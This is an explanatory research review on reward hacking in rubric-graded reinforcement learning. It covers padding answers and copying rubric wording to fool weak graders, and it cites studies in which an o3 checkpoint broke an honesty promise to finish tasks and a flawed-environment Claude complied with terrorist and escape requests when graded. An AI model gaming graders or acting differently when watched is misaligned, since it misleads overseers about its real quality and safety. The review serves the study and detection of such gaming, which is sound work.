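If only 5 per cent of credits are rechecked at random, the penalty for failing a recheck must be very large to deter gaming. When a false credit is worth 1 point, seeking it lowers the average reward only if an answer that fails the recheck loses more than 19 points. A penalty that large would do serious damage whenever the strong grader was wrong. Instead of rechecking at random, a developer could concentrate on criteria that the weak grader has suddenly started to credit much more often.

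## Does showing the policy the rubric increase gaming?

Policies can game a rubric they have never seen, so hiding it does not prevent gaming. It is unclear whether showing the rubric makes gaming worse, and there are good arguments on both sides. The closest experiments either varied what the policy could see without measuring gaming, or measured how models respond to a grader's preferences on tasks without rubrics.

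### Four ways to know what earns credit

A policy can learn what its grader rewards in several ways, and they may affect gaming differently.

| Case | What the policy knows | What training can teach it |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric shown throughout training | Every criterion for the current prompt | To follow a list of criteria |
| Rubric as a temporary aid | Some criteria early in training, none later | To write such answers without the list |
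| Rubric shown only at evaluation | Every criterion, after training has ended | Nothing |
| General knowledge of graders | What graders usually reward | To adapt to the grader it expects |

A high score at evaluation shows that a model can follow a list of criteria, but not what the model would have learned if it had seen the list throughout training.

### Covering everything or aiming at the list

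The argument for showing the policy the rubric is that hiding it encourages padding. Suppose an answer about the toddler's fever could make 20 sensible points, and five of them earn equal credit under the rubric. If the policy can't see the rubric, each point it adds raises its expected score by 0.05 out of 1, and only including all 20 guarantees full marks. With the rubric in the prompt, it can get full marks by making just the five that earn credit. If each point has a 15 per cent chance of being wrong, the 20-point answer contains three errors on average, compared with 0.75 in the five-point answer.

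A visible rubric could also reduce some near misses. If the policy's prompt includes the criterion "gives a paracetamol dose by weight and the minimum time between doses", the policy should write fewer half-complete answers that the grader accepts by mistake. If the rubric shows whether hospital or home care earns credit, the policy also gains nothing by recommending both.

A policy that takes the right recommendation from the rubric may not learn to work it out from a child's symptoms, and it will have no rubric when a real parent asks. It also has less reason to include anything the rubric leaves out. If the rubric doesn't mention seizures, the policy gains nothing by explaining what to do about one. A policy that can't see the rubric might include that advice in case it earns credit.

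The policy can also copy the rubric's wording. Given the criterion "explains why a rash that does not fade under pressure needs emergency care", it could write "It is important to understand why a rash that does not fade under pressure needs emergency care." This doesn't explain why, but a grader that accepts any mention of the topic might give it credit. A policy that hasn't seen the rubric would rarely write such a sentence.

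Finally, a visible rubric may make grading errors more influential. If all 16 answers in a group meet nearly every criterion, their scores will be almost equal, and GRPO will magnify the small differences that remain, including those caused by the grader's mistakes. This follows from how GRPO works, but the experiments described here did not test it.

### How a hidden rubric leaks

The policies in Mahmoud and colleagues' training runs learned to game rubrics they never saw. The policies' prompts contained only the user's message, with no system instruction.

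The policy could learn about the rubrics through its scores. The medical training set had 12,519 prompts, and the policy wrote 16 answers to each prompt in each of five passes through the data. It therefore received 80 scores per prompt, or about a million in total. Eighty scores are probably too few to reveal a whole rubric. But many rubrics reward similar things, such as advice to see a doctor, so a policy can learn what usually earns credit without knowing what any one rubric contains.

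Hiding the rubric therefore mainly removes information specific to each prompt. It does little to prevent habits that raise scores on most prompts, such as adding disclaimers or writing longer answers.

### What happens when an untrained model sees the criteria

Mahmoud and colleagues also put the criteria in the prompt at evaluation, as part of a check on a diagnostic that uses the policy's own probabilities. They listed the criteria without their weights and told the model to follow them closely without mentioning them, but to stay truthful and safe if a criterion required otherwise. The model wrote one answer to each of 300 test prompts per subject, and the three reference models graded the answers.

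The table compares these scores with the same policy's scores when it saw only the question. It covers the two training runs that used the weaker grader, GPT-4o-mini.

| Policy and prompt | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Before training, question only | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Best checkpoint, question only | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Before training, criteria shown | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Best checkpoint, criteria shown | 0.83 | 0.69 |

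In medicine, showing the original model the criteria raised its score by 0.51, almost four times as much as training did when the policy saw only the question. In science, showing the criteria raised the score more than six times as much as question-only training did.

These scores measure how easily the model can satisfy the criteria when it knows them, not how much it games them. The original model wasn't trained against any rubric, so it had no chance to learn a grader's weaknesses. The three reference models also had to agree before a criterion counted as met, so most of the credit was probably deserved.

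Many criteria also contain the answer. A model that didn't know how plasma volume changes in pregnancy could copy the fact from the prompt and earn the credit legitimately. The answer would be better, but the credit wouldn't be evidence that the model already knew the fact.

Mahmoud and colleagues report no comparison of the two sets of answers that doesn't use the rubric, so it is unclear whether the higher scores came at the expense of quality. The answers written with the criteria could be more useful, or they could be awkward lists of 26 required statements.

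An older experiment, *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), compared scores under a visible rubric with human judgments. A language model revised college application essays five times. One copy of the model acted as the author and another as the judge, and both had the same rubric, which covered grammar, depth, detail and style. After each revision, the judge gave the author scores and written suggestions.

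When GPT-3.5 both revised the work and judged it, the judge's scores rose well above those of human graders, and the human scores fell in the last round. The humans used the same rubric, so the disagreement was about how to apply it. Both sets of scores kept rising only on grammar and punctuation. When GPT-4 filled both roles, the judge's scores were also inflated, but human scores rose in the later rounds too. The experiment involved no training, so a model can drift towards what a judge over-rewards just by revising its work in response to feedback.

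The visible rubric may not have caused this. Pan and colleagues varied how many earlier rounds the author and the judge could see. With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores diverged from the human scores when both saw the same number of rounds, but the gap was not statistically significant when they saw different numbers. The author had the rubric in every condition, so visibility alone can't explain the difference. Pan and colleagues suggest that two copies of one model with the same context misread the rubric in the same way. They did not test an author without the rubric, so we can't tell from this experiment whether hiding it would have helped.

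### A rubric that fades during training

Zhou and colleagues' method, RuscaRL, shows the policy some of the rubric's criteria early in training and then withdraws them, which they call scaffolding. Without this help, a small model may rarely write a good answer, which leaves GRPO little to reinforce. The grader always scores answers against the full rubric.

For answer *i* in a group of *G*, the share of criteria in the prompt is

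$$\lambda_i(t)=\frac{G-i}{G-1}\times\frac{1}{1+e^{\alpha(t-t_0)}}$$

where *t* runs from 0 at the start of training to 1 at the end. The first factor varies the help within a group. With *G* = 8 and a rubric of seven criteria, the first answer initially gets all seven, the second gets six, and the eighth gets none. The second factor removes the help over time. In the main experiment α = 125 and *t*<sub>0</sub> = 0.2, so the factor falls from 0.99 to 0.01 between 16 and 24 per cent of the way through training. After that, the policy works without the rubric.

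The prompt divides the selected criteria into points to include and points to avoid. It tells the policy not to mention them and says that revealing access to them would count as cheating. This stops the policy from learning to refer to a list that real users won't have provided, but it also makes answers written to satisfy the rubric harder to recognise.

When RuscaRL updates the policy, it calculates the probability of each answer as if the prompt had contained only the question. This trains the policy to give, without the rubric, the kind of answer it wrote with the rubric's help. RuscaRL scored 56.4 on HealthBench-500, a set of 500 HealthBench conversations that Zhou and colleagues kept out of training. When they left the criteria in the prompt for the probability calculation, the score was 45.7, lower than the 52.0 from ordinary training with a hidden rubric.

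They also trained a policy with the full rubric in every prompt, following an earlier method called MeRF. The table compares the approaches for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B, the version without instruction tuning.

| Model and test | Before training | Rubric hidden | Always shown | Fading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct, HealthBench-500 | 23.4 | 52.0 | 36.8 | 56.4 |
| Instruct, LLMEval-Med | 48.0 | 56.5 | 56.1 | 65.3 |
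| Instruct, MedQA | 61.8 | 62.3 | 57.9 | 63.5 |
| Base, HealthBench-500 | 8.5 | 42.0 | 21.7 | 46.3 |
| Base, LLMEval-Med | 28.2 | 46.5 | 44.4 | 47.9 |
| Base, MedQA | 55.3 | 48.2 | 60.3 | 58.2 |

Fading the rubric out did best on five of the six rows. Always showing the rubric did much worse than hiding it on HealthBench-500, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to overfitting to the guidance. That is plausible, since the policy apparently first had to work without the rubric at test time. The disadvantage was much smaller on LLMEval-Med, another medical test.

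None of these scores measures gaming. HealthBench-500 takes its rubrics from the same collection as the training data and uses GPT-4.1 as the grader, so longer answers that cover more criteria would score higher even if they were worse overall. The policy that always saw the rubric might have scored lower because it learned less medicine, or because it learned fewer tricks for meeting criteria it couldn't see.

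MedQA provides a limited check for gaming because it is a multiple-choice test with an answer key and no grader to fool. For the instruction-tuned model, the hidden-rubric policy improved slightly on MedQA, and the policy that always saw the rubric got worse. For the base model, the hidden-rubric policy gained 33.5 points on HealthBench-500 but lost 7.1 on MedQA, while always showing the rubric raised both scores. That loss on MedQA could be a sign of gaming, or training on long answers could have made the base model worse at choosing from a list of options. Because hiding the rubric gave better MedQA results for one model and showing it gave better results for the other, these results can't show which approach leads to more gaming.

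Zhou and colleagues address superficial compliance with a case study of a user who vomits after every attempt to eat. The original model's answer earned 13 of 45 points and the RuscaRL policy's earned all 45. But they scored both answers with the HealthBench rubric, so the comparison can't show whether the second answer is better or only fits the rubric better. The rubric rewards naming various causes, and the RuscaRL policy's answer names ten possible ones, including both viral gastroenteritis and "stomach virus". The list may help the user, but a policy that had learned to cover everything would also produce such a list.

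Showing the policy a rubric for only part of training could even help it discover new exploits. After training with RuscaRL, 321 test answers had tokens that were, on average, more than twice as probable under the trained policy as under the original, compared with 45 answers after ordinary rubric training. Zhou and colleagues treat this as useful exploration, and many of the most unusual answers earned much higher scores. But if the criteria also prompt the policy to write sentences that fool the grader, GRPO will reinforce those too, and the policy may keep writing them after the rubric is removed.

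### Models that know what graders like

Some models have a general idea of what graders reward and change their behaviour to suit it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. Reward-seeking is narrower than gaming. A policy that adds disclaimers because they scored well in training is gaming its reward, but it is reward-seeking only if its beliefs about the grader influence what it does.

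The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, changed those beliefs directly by fine-tuning two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents stated that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other's stated the reverse. The documents did not describe how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

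Giving the grader and the leadership opposite preferences matters because, in earlier trials with only one preference, models sometimes assumed that everyone else shared it. A model that followed the grader could then have been trying to please its users. To check their method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models to please a known party (the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership). On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time.

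They then tested two checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. In one task, the model could finish its work only by breaking an explicit promise of honesty to a supervisor. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
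| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before reading any documents, the late checkpoint broke the promise in close to 87 per cent of trials. Documents saying that the grader rewards completion left that rate almost unchanged, and documents saying that it rewards honesty lowered it to 9 per cent. Learning about the grader therefore did not raise dishonesty from 9 to 87 per cent. Højmark and colleagues suspect that both sets of documents made the models more honest by drawing attention to honesty.

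So telling a reward-seeking model what its grader rewards can improve its behaviour if the grader rewards the right thing. By the same reasoning, a visible rubric that penalises false claims might make such a model more careful, while one that requires a definite answer regardless of the evidence might make it bluff. It isn't clear that the improvement would last once the model believed nobody was grading it.

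The same pattern appeared with harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 coding evaluations, later o3 checkpoints sided with the grader more than earlier ones, although the trend varied by evaluation. Training made comparatively little difference when the documents described a conflict between two other parties.

Models can also infer a grader's preferences from context. In one example that Højmark and colleagues selected as striking, a user asked a late o3 checkpoint for an odd number, but data attached to the prompt revealed that the grader rewarded even ones. The model gave an even number. They also cite Anthropic's finding that early training snapshots of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would probably check and tailored their answers to it. A model that does this can guess much of a rubric even when the rubric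 is hidden.

In Anthropic research from August 2026, Qi and colleagues deliberately trained a version of Claude in badly flawed environments. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, this model still refused ordinary requests to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet, but complied when the prompt said it would be graded and a grader was clearly visible. The blog doesn't say how often the model complied. Because the statement about grading and the visible grader were introduced together, the blog's account can't show how much the visible grader contributed.

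It is uncertain how far these findings apply to rubrics. The o3 experiments used coding and honesty tasks, and the training was very different from a few hundred steps on medical questions. The small policies in the rubric experiments gamed their rewards even though they may not represent the grader in any useful way. Visibility could matter more for larger models, which can reason about the grader and what it will miss. Claude Opus 5 exploited many of the rubrics it could read in Qin and colleagues' tests, but it was told to.

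### An experiment that could settle it

In the studies described here, only Zhou and colleagues varied the rubric's visibility during training, and they did not measure gaming. A direct test would train copies of one policy on the same questions, with the same grader and amount of compute, and vary only whether the prompt includes the rubric.

| Training prompt | What the condition tests |
|---|---|
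| Question only | Gaming with a hidden rubric |
| Question and a notice that a grader will score the answer by rubric | The effect of knowing about the grader |
| Question and the rewarded criteria | The effect of seeing the criteria |
| Question and the rewarded criteria, withdrawn after a quarter of training | The effect of temporary help |

Each condition would need several training runs, because chance can produce differences of a few points, as it did in the dropout experiments. After training, every policy should answer new questions both with and without criteria in the prompt. Otherwise, a policy that learned to depend on the criteria could look worse only because they were missing.

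The researchers would split each rubric in two before training. One part would provide the reward and, in some conditions, appear in the prompt. The policy would never see the other, held-out part or earn reward for meeting its criteria. Near-duplicate criteria should go in the same part, so that meeting a rewarded criterion doesn't automatically satisfy a held-out one.

Suppose the hidden-rubric policy gains 20 points on the rewarded criteria and 12 on the held-out ones. If the visible-rubric policy gains 30 and 6, less of its improvement carries over, which suggests it learned to target the listed criteria. If it gains 30 and 18, the same share carries over as with the hidden rubric, and these scores provide no evidence that visibility made gaming worse.

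Criteria held out from the same rubrics would probably favour the hidden-rubric policy, because they mostly reward including things, and a policy that pads its answers would meet more of them by chance. Human experts should therefore also compare the answers, without seeing the rubric or knowing which policy wrote them. If the answers to different questions are independent, about 200 comparisons would usually be enough to detect a 60 to 40 preference, and about 800 to detect a 55 to 45 preference.

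Other measurements could show how each policy games its reward. If hiding the rubric encourages padding, answers should lengthen most when the prompt contains only the question. If showing the rubric encourages superficial matches, answers should repeat more of its wording, and the training grader should credit more criteria that stronger models judge unmet.

Large models would complicate the experiment because they may detect that they are being tested. In an example from Højmark and colleagues, GPT-5.5 identified a conflict between a grader and a user as a test and sided with the user. The experiment looks affordable with small policies. Mahmoud and colleagues' main runs each took about a day and a half on 16 GPUs, so four conditions with three runs each would need roughly 7,000 GPU-hours, plus the cost of the reference graders and the experts.

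## Can held-out criteria and graders reveal overfitting?

Splitting each rubric into rewarded and held-out criteria is useful in any training run, not just in an experiment on visibility. If scores rise on the rewarded criteria but hardly move on the held-out ones, the policy has overfitted to the rewarded criteria. A grader that wasn't used in training can reveal a different problem, overfitting to the training grader. Both checks can miss problems, since padding can also raise scores on held-out criteria, and a new grader that uses the same rubric can't detect flaws the rubric doesn't cover.

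### What each check can detect

| Check | What it changes | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out criteria for the same prompts | The criteria | Gains limited to the rewarded criteria | Habits that help on both sets |
| Independently written rubric | The criteria and their writer | Omissions that the second writer noticed | Omissions common to both rubrics |
| Grader from another model family | The grader | Grading errors | Everything the rubric omits |
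| Rubric-free comparison | Removes the rubric | Quality lost outside the rubric | Errors and biases of the judging models |

A new grader can't reveal that a rubric is missing a criterion. If the rubric lacks the aspirin item, even a panel of flawless graders would give full marks to answer B, which recommends aspirin for the toddler's fever.

Rubrics miss medical errors in the same way. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) inserted errors into medical answers, and clinicians judged that many of these errors could change a diagnosis or treatment. The clinicians were unanimous about wrong doses and thresholds, yet these were among the errors that the rubrics detected least well. Checking answers against outside evidence caught some of the missed errors, but it also flagged original answers, so it is hard to say how well this check worked.

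A new grader should come from a different model family than the training grader. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used Doubao-mini as the training grader. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and another grader from Doubao-mini's family both found that training made medical answers worse on criteria written by physicians, but the related grader found a smaller loss. The related grader accepted answers that DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected on about a quarter of those criteria before training and nearly half after.

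It also helps to change either the grader or the prompts, but not both at once. *MetaRubric* (2026) plots the training reward alongside scores that three stronger graders gave on separate test prompts, so a gap between the curves could come from the graders or the prompts. Mahmoud and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by having both kinds of grader score the same answers.

Rubric-free comparison can reveal omissions, but the result may depend on the judging model. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical comparison, each of the three judging models preferred the original policy on 68 to 73 per cent of prompts. The science comparisons in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* were much less consistent. GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model 90.3 per cent of the time, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred it only 1.2 per cent.

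### Rewarding 14 criteria and holding out 6

Suppose each rubric has 20 criteria, but the training reward uses only 14 of them and the other six are held out. The table shows how many criteria the policy's answers meet on average.

| Criteria | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 rewarded | 30% (4.2 criteria) | 70% (9.8 criteria) | 40 points |
| 6 held out | 30% (1.8 criteria) | 40% (2.4 criteria) | 10 points |
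| All 20 | 30% (6.0 criteria) | 61% (12.2 criteria) | 31 points |

The score on the full rubric doubles, but it rises by 40 points on the rewarded criteria and only 10 on the held-out ones. The 30-point difference is specific to what training rewarded.

The gap doesn't show whether those 30 points are false. The policy may have learned real facts that the 14 criteria require, or it may have learned near misses that the grader accepts. A reference grader can help separate the two. Suppose it also gives the policy 30 per cent on both sets before training, but 45 per cent on the rewarded set and 38 per cent on the held-out set afterwards. Then 25 of the 40 points gained on the rewarded set were false credit, and the real gains on the two sets were 15 and 8 points.

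Six criteria on one prompt are far too few for this test, since the expected ten-point gain is only 0.6 of a criterion. With 300 prompts there are 1,800 held-out verdicts. If they were independent, the margin of error on the gain would be about three points, but verdicts on the same answer tend to be correlated, so the real margin is wider.

The two sets also have to be equally difficult at the start. If the held-out score had started at 85 per cent, it couldn't have risen more than 15 points. Equal starting averages are not enough, though. Suppose the policy always meets two of the six held-out criteria and never meets the other four, because they require knowledge it lacks. That set would stay at 33 per cent even if the policy improved a lot in other ways.

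The simplest solution is to choose the held-out criteria at random for each prompt, so that differences in difficulty average out over many prompts. With fewer prompts, the developer can first estimate the difficulty of each criterion. One version of the method in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* estimates it as 1 minus twice the pass rate, which runs from −1 for a criterion that answers always meet to 1 for one they never meet. The developer can then group criteria of similar difficulty and hold out some from each group. The developer has to do this before training, because later pass rates reflect what training rewarded, and matching the sets on those rates would hide the gap that the test is meant to detect.

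Near-duplicates can hide overfitting. Suppose two of the six held-out criteria restate rewarded ones, as the criteria on the upper age limit did in the nursemaid's elbow rubric. Those two rise to 70 per cent along with the originals. For the held-out average to be 40 per cent, the other four must be at 25 per cent:

$$\frac{2\times 70+4\times 25}{6}=40$$

The apparent ten-point gain then conceals a five-point fall on everything that was really new.

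Held-out criteria can also suggest overfitting where there is none. In *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026), a model that generates rubrics during training copied two existing criteria word for word and reversed their signs. If one criterion of such a pair is rewarded and the other is held out, every gain on the first causes an equal loss on the second. This would look like severe overfitting, although the only fault is that the rubric contradicts itself.

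A random split has another weakness when the policy can't see the rubric. On new prompts, neither part of the rubric has been used for training, and the criteria were divided at random. Both scores should therefore rise equally, whether the policy has improved or has just learned to pad its answers. A gap can appear only on the training prompts, where the policy was rewarded on one part of the rubric.

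A developer can detect general habits by holding out a whole type of criterion on every prompt, for example by rewarding coverage and layout but never accuracy. *When Rubrics Change* (2026) uses this kind of split for models that grade essays. Its six rubrics cover three skills, and each model is trained on the rubrics for two skills and tested on the third. Holding out a whole type also keeps most near-duplicate criteria in the same set, but it makes the training and held-out sets harder to match in difficulty.

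Held-out criteria also need to follow from the user's question. *Relic* (2026), a paper on agents, gives the example of a specification that requires support for JSON and CSV files, with a hidden test that also requires YAML. Failing that test doesn't show that an agent failed the task as stated. Similarly, an answer shouldn't count as overfitted because it lacks a section titled "Upper Age Limit" that the user didn't ask for.

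### The closest published test

A limited literature search found no study that rewards some of a prompt's criteria and holds out the rest. The closest is *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, which trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and then had DeepSeek-V4-Pro grade its HealthBench answers. The score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on the criteria written for each conversation, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a separate set of consensus criteria from physicians, which test whether the answer gets the main decision right for the user.

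One test prompt was "My baby has a fever." The trained policy replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both consensus criteria for that prompt. One criterion requires that the answer not bury the referral to a doctor in verbose text.

This comparison differs from the 14-and-6 split in two ways. The training rubrics came from another collection, so training didn't directly reward either set of HealthBench criteria, and the two scores started far apart. But a difference in difficulty can't easily explain why one score rose while the other fell by half, and the same model graded both. The result is good evidence that the policy learned to cover more points while getting worse at the decision.

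Many independently written rubrics would have missed this. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, the ordinary HealthBench score helped detect grader error, since it peaked within 50 to 100 steps of the reference graders' score. But it also rose by almost half in the run with the strong grader, even though rubric-free comparison favoured the original policy. Most HealthBench criteria reward a response for what it includes, so padding can raise that score too.

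In *Rubrics on Trial* (2026), three small models trained with generated rubrics on general conversations all improved on the physician-written criteria of HealthBench-Hard. The improvement makes it unlikely that they had only memorised their training rubrics, but it doesn't rule out that they scored higher by padding their answers.

### The self-internalization gap

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a check called the self-internalization gap, which needs no grader. It measures how closely the policy's ordinary answers resemble those it would write if shown the rubric. They calculate it every 25 steps.

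First, the policy writes ten answers to each of 300 test prompts with the rubric in its instructions. The same policy then calculates how probable each of those answers is in two situations, once with the rubric still in view and once with only the question. The gap is the average difference:

$$\Delta=\frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\left(\ell_{ij}^{\text{question}}-\ell_{ij}^{\text{rubric}}\right)$$

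Here *N* is the number of prompts (300) and *K* is the number of answers to each (10). The two *ℓ* terms are the average log-probabilities per token of answer *j* to prompt *i*, without and with the rubric. Δ is normally negative because the answers are more probable under the condition in which the policy wrote them.

Suppose the average log-probability is −0.6 with the rubric and −1.0 without it. The gap is −0.4, so a typical token is about 1.5 times as probable with the rubric. If training raises the log-probability without the rubric to −0.8, the gap shrinks to −0.2 and the ratio falls to about 1.2. The policy has become more likely to write, without seeing the rubric, what it would have written after seeing it.

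In the four main runs, the gap correlated with the reference graders' scores at 0.91 to 0.97. Some correlation is expected because both measures rise during training, so the turning points are better evidence. With the weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, the gap stopped closing partway through training, near the reference score's peak, while the training reward kept rising almost to the end.

A developer could therefore use the gap to decide when to stop training. In medical runs with the weak grader, the gap and the reference score reached their best values at the same step for the policies with 7 and 14 billion parameters (steps 250 and 200, respectively). For the policy with 32 billion, the gap was best at step 325 and the reference score at step 400. Stopping when the gap was best would have lost at most 0.13 points of reference score, a modest improvement over the 0.45 to 1.81 points lost by choosing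 the checkpoint with the highest training reward.

Mahmoud and colleagues found that answers written with the rubric in view kept scoring well throughout training, so a drop in that standard doesn't explain why the gap closed. They also argue that longer answers don't explain it, because answers lengthened most in the runs where the gap stalled. But that comparison is between runs, and boilerplate could still shrink the average gap within a run. If 400 tokens have an average gap of −0.3 and the policy adds 200 tokens of boilerplate that it would write with or without the rubric, the average shrinks to −0.2 even though the original 400 haven't improved.

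The most important assumption is that answers written to satisfy the rubric are good. In the medical run with the strong grader, the gap kept narrowing until the end of training, so a developer relying on it would have continued training. Yet the original policy did better in a rubric-free comparison. Like a new grader using the old rubric, the gap can't reveal problems that the rubric misses.

It is also untested as a live stopping rule. Mahmoud and colleagues found each peak by looking back over a finished run, whereas a developer would have to decide during the run whether a small decline was real. All their policies came from the Qwen2.5 family, and the signal might be less useful with a model that follows a long list of criteria less reliably.

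### An agent that reads the training log

None of these measures shows which habit the policy has learned. Wang and colleagues built the Reward Hacking Detection Agent (RHDA) to identify such habits, and tested it on the six CHERRL runs in which a policy learned to exploit a planted bias.

RHDA is a language model with tools for reading and analysing a training log. The log contains the step number, prompt, answer, total score and rubric, but not the clean score or the planted bonus. RHDA compares early and late answers, proposes a habit that may have spread, and counts how often it appears at different steps. It then narrows the search to the period when the habit spread and reports an onset step with its evidence.

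The table compares its estimates with the reference onsets. RHDA, the first version of Claude Code (a general coding agent) and the fixed monitor all used the model Qwen3.5-plus. The fixed monitor had no tools. It judged three answers, along with the policy's written reasoning, at each of 16 evenly spaced steps.

| Run | Reference onset (range) | RHDA | Claude Code with Qwen3.5-plus | Claude Code with Claude Opus | Fixed monitor |
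|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct, words | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 220 | 151 | 169 |
| VerInstruct, layout | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 341 | 121 | 283 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 490 | 470 | 332 |
| HealthBench, tone | 68 (68–79) | 75 | 91 | 90 | Missed |
| HealthBench, words | 91 (91–95) | 86 | 96 | 110 | Missed |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 | 474 | 450 | Missed |

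RHDA was off by 20 steps on average. Claude Code was off by 33 with the same model and by 46 with Claude Opus. Most of RHDA's error came from the layout run, though its estimate there was still within the reference range. The fixed monitor missed half the runs, and giving it the scores didn't help.

RHDA identified when a habit began more accurately than what the habit was. Using another Qwen model, it estimated that self-praise on HealthBench began only one step before it actually did, but it mislabeled the habit as a format template. A developer who relied on that label might have added a criterion against rigid layouts without addressing the self-praise.

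The search can also fail. In a development run with another model, the agent compared little more than the first and last checkpoints. It reported an onset at step 631, when the habit was already obvious, instead of step 116. When Wang and colleagues limited the number of tool calls, estimates were often far too late for the same reason.

A basic gap in the test is that it doesn't measure how often RHDA raises a false alarm, since all six runs contained gaming. Wang and colleagues had two further runs in which the policy never learned the planted feature, and testing the agent on those would have been a useful start. RHDA also had tools for detecting known kinds of exploit that Claude Code lacked. The planted habits left repeated phrases or layouts in the text, and a policy that earns credit with a different vague sentence on every prompt would be much harder to catch.

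RHDA analyzed each log after training had ended, when the log already included the habit's later development. It hasn't been shown to give an early warning from only the first part of a log.

### When to run each check

Developers can run the first check before any training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. A harmless paraphrase changed it by about 1 point. With these results, a developer could fix the rubric, or the way its points add up, before training.

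The table gives a possible schedule. Its call counts are for a grader that marks a whole rubric in one call, as in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments.

| When | Check | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Score 300 answers, plus four edits and a paraphrase of each | 1,800 calls to the training grader |
| Throughout training | Held-out criteria on training prompts | Almost no extra grading, but fewer criteria in the reward |
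| Every 25 steps | Self-internalization gap on 300 prompts | 3,000 answers from the policy, and no grader |
| Every 50 steps | Strong grader from another family on 300 test answers | 300 calls, or 900 for a panel of three |
| At step 50 and before choosing a checkpoint | Rubric-free comparison on 300 prompts, with three models and both answer orders | 1,800 calls to strong models |
| After training, or when scores diverge | Agent that reads the log | About 5 cents per run for RHDA |

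Holding out criteria adds little work, because the training grader can mark all 20 criteria while a program counts only 14 towards the reward. The main drawback is that the policy gets no credit for meeting the other six. To limit this, a developer could split the rubrics of only 300 training prompts, 2.4 per cent of Mahmoud and colleagues' medical set, and never hold out a criterion essential for safety.

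Some of the expensive checks should run before training ends. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* retrained its medical policies to see how they changed over time, the score on the consensus criteria fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 of 300 steps.

The developer's response should depend on which check fails. If a strong grader rejects much of the credit gained during training, the developer needs a better training grader or an earlier checkpoint. If only the rubric-free comparison shows a decline, the rubric needs to be revised.

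The prompts used to choose a checkpoint shouldn't also be used to report its final score. *Autorubric* monitored ten checkpoints on 81 prompts and reported the best one's score on those same prompts, where it had risen from 0.756 to 0.795. Some of that gain may be luck, since the highest of ten noisy scores tends to be too high. A second set of prompts, left unused until the checkpoint had been chosen, would give a fairer estimate.

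## What does blinded comparison by experts add?

In a blinded comparison, experts choose between two answers without knowing which model wrote each. This can reveal flaws that every model in a panel overlooks. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed study of a rubric-trained model, reports that experts preferred the trained model's research plans in 70 per cent of comparisons, but more often found the original model's plans clearer and easier to carry out. Such studies are expensive, and experts can also be fooled.

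### Three models, fewer than two opinions

Suppose three models from different companies all accept "Rashes are common with viral fevers" as a warning about a dangerous rash. Their agreement looks like three separate opinions, but models often make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, convert a panel of *n* judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

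$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Here ρ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the better of two answers about 92 per cent of the time on 400 test pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were about as informative as 3/(1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4 independent judges. Choosing judges from different companies hardly helped. The average correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between three Gemini models.

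Errors by leading models and small open models had a correlation of only 0.07, so mixing the two adds independent information, but it doesn't always improve accuracy. A mixed panel of eleven was right 91.5 per cent of the time by majority vote, compared with 93.3 per cent for the three leading models alone.

Even a unanimous panel can be wrong. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine models gave the wrong answer on 5.1 per cent of items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. Neither experiment involved rubric grading, where the correlation between models' errors could be higher or lower.

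Experts also have blind spots, but probably different ones. In *MedRealMM* (2026), a test of medical consultation, physicians and three models graded the same answers with the same rubrics. The models' average scores differed from one another by less than 3 per cent, while the physicians' were about 7 points higher. Close agreement among models can therefore hide a difference from people, though this result doesn't show who was right.

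### What to hide from the experts

Removing the models' names may not be enough to blind the experts. If the trained policy opens every answer with a bulleted summary, an expert may recognise its style after a few pairs and start judging the style instead of the answers. Researchers can check for this by asking experts at the end to guess which answers came from the trained policy.

The rubric also needs to stay hidden until the experts have made their choices. If it lacks the aspirin item, an expert who works through it may overlook the aspirin too. In *RubricBench* (2026), two people compared 100 pairs of answers. They picked the better answer 92 per cent of the time with rubrics written by people, but only 61 per cent with rubrics written by a model.

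Rubrics can also be poor at detecting differences in quality. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), people put about 67 per cent of pairs in the right order when they compared outputs directly, and 54 per cent when they scored them with a rubric.

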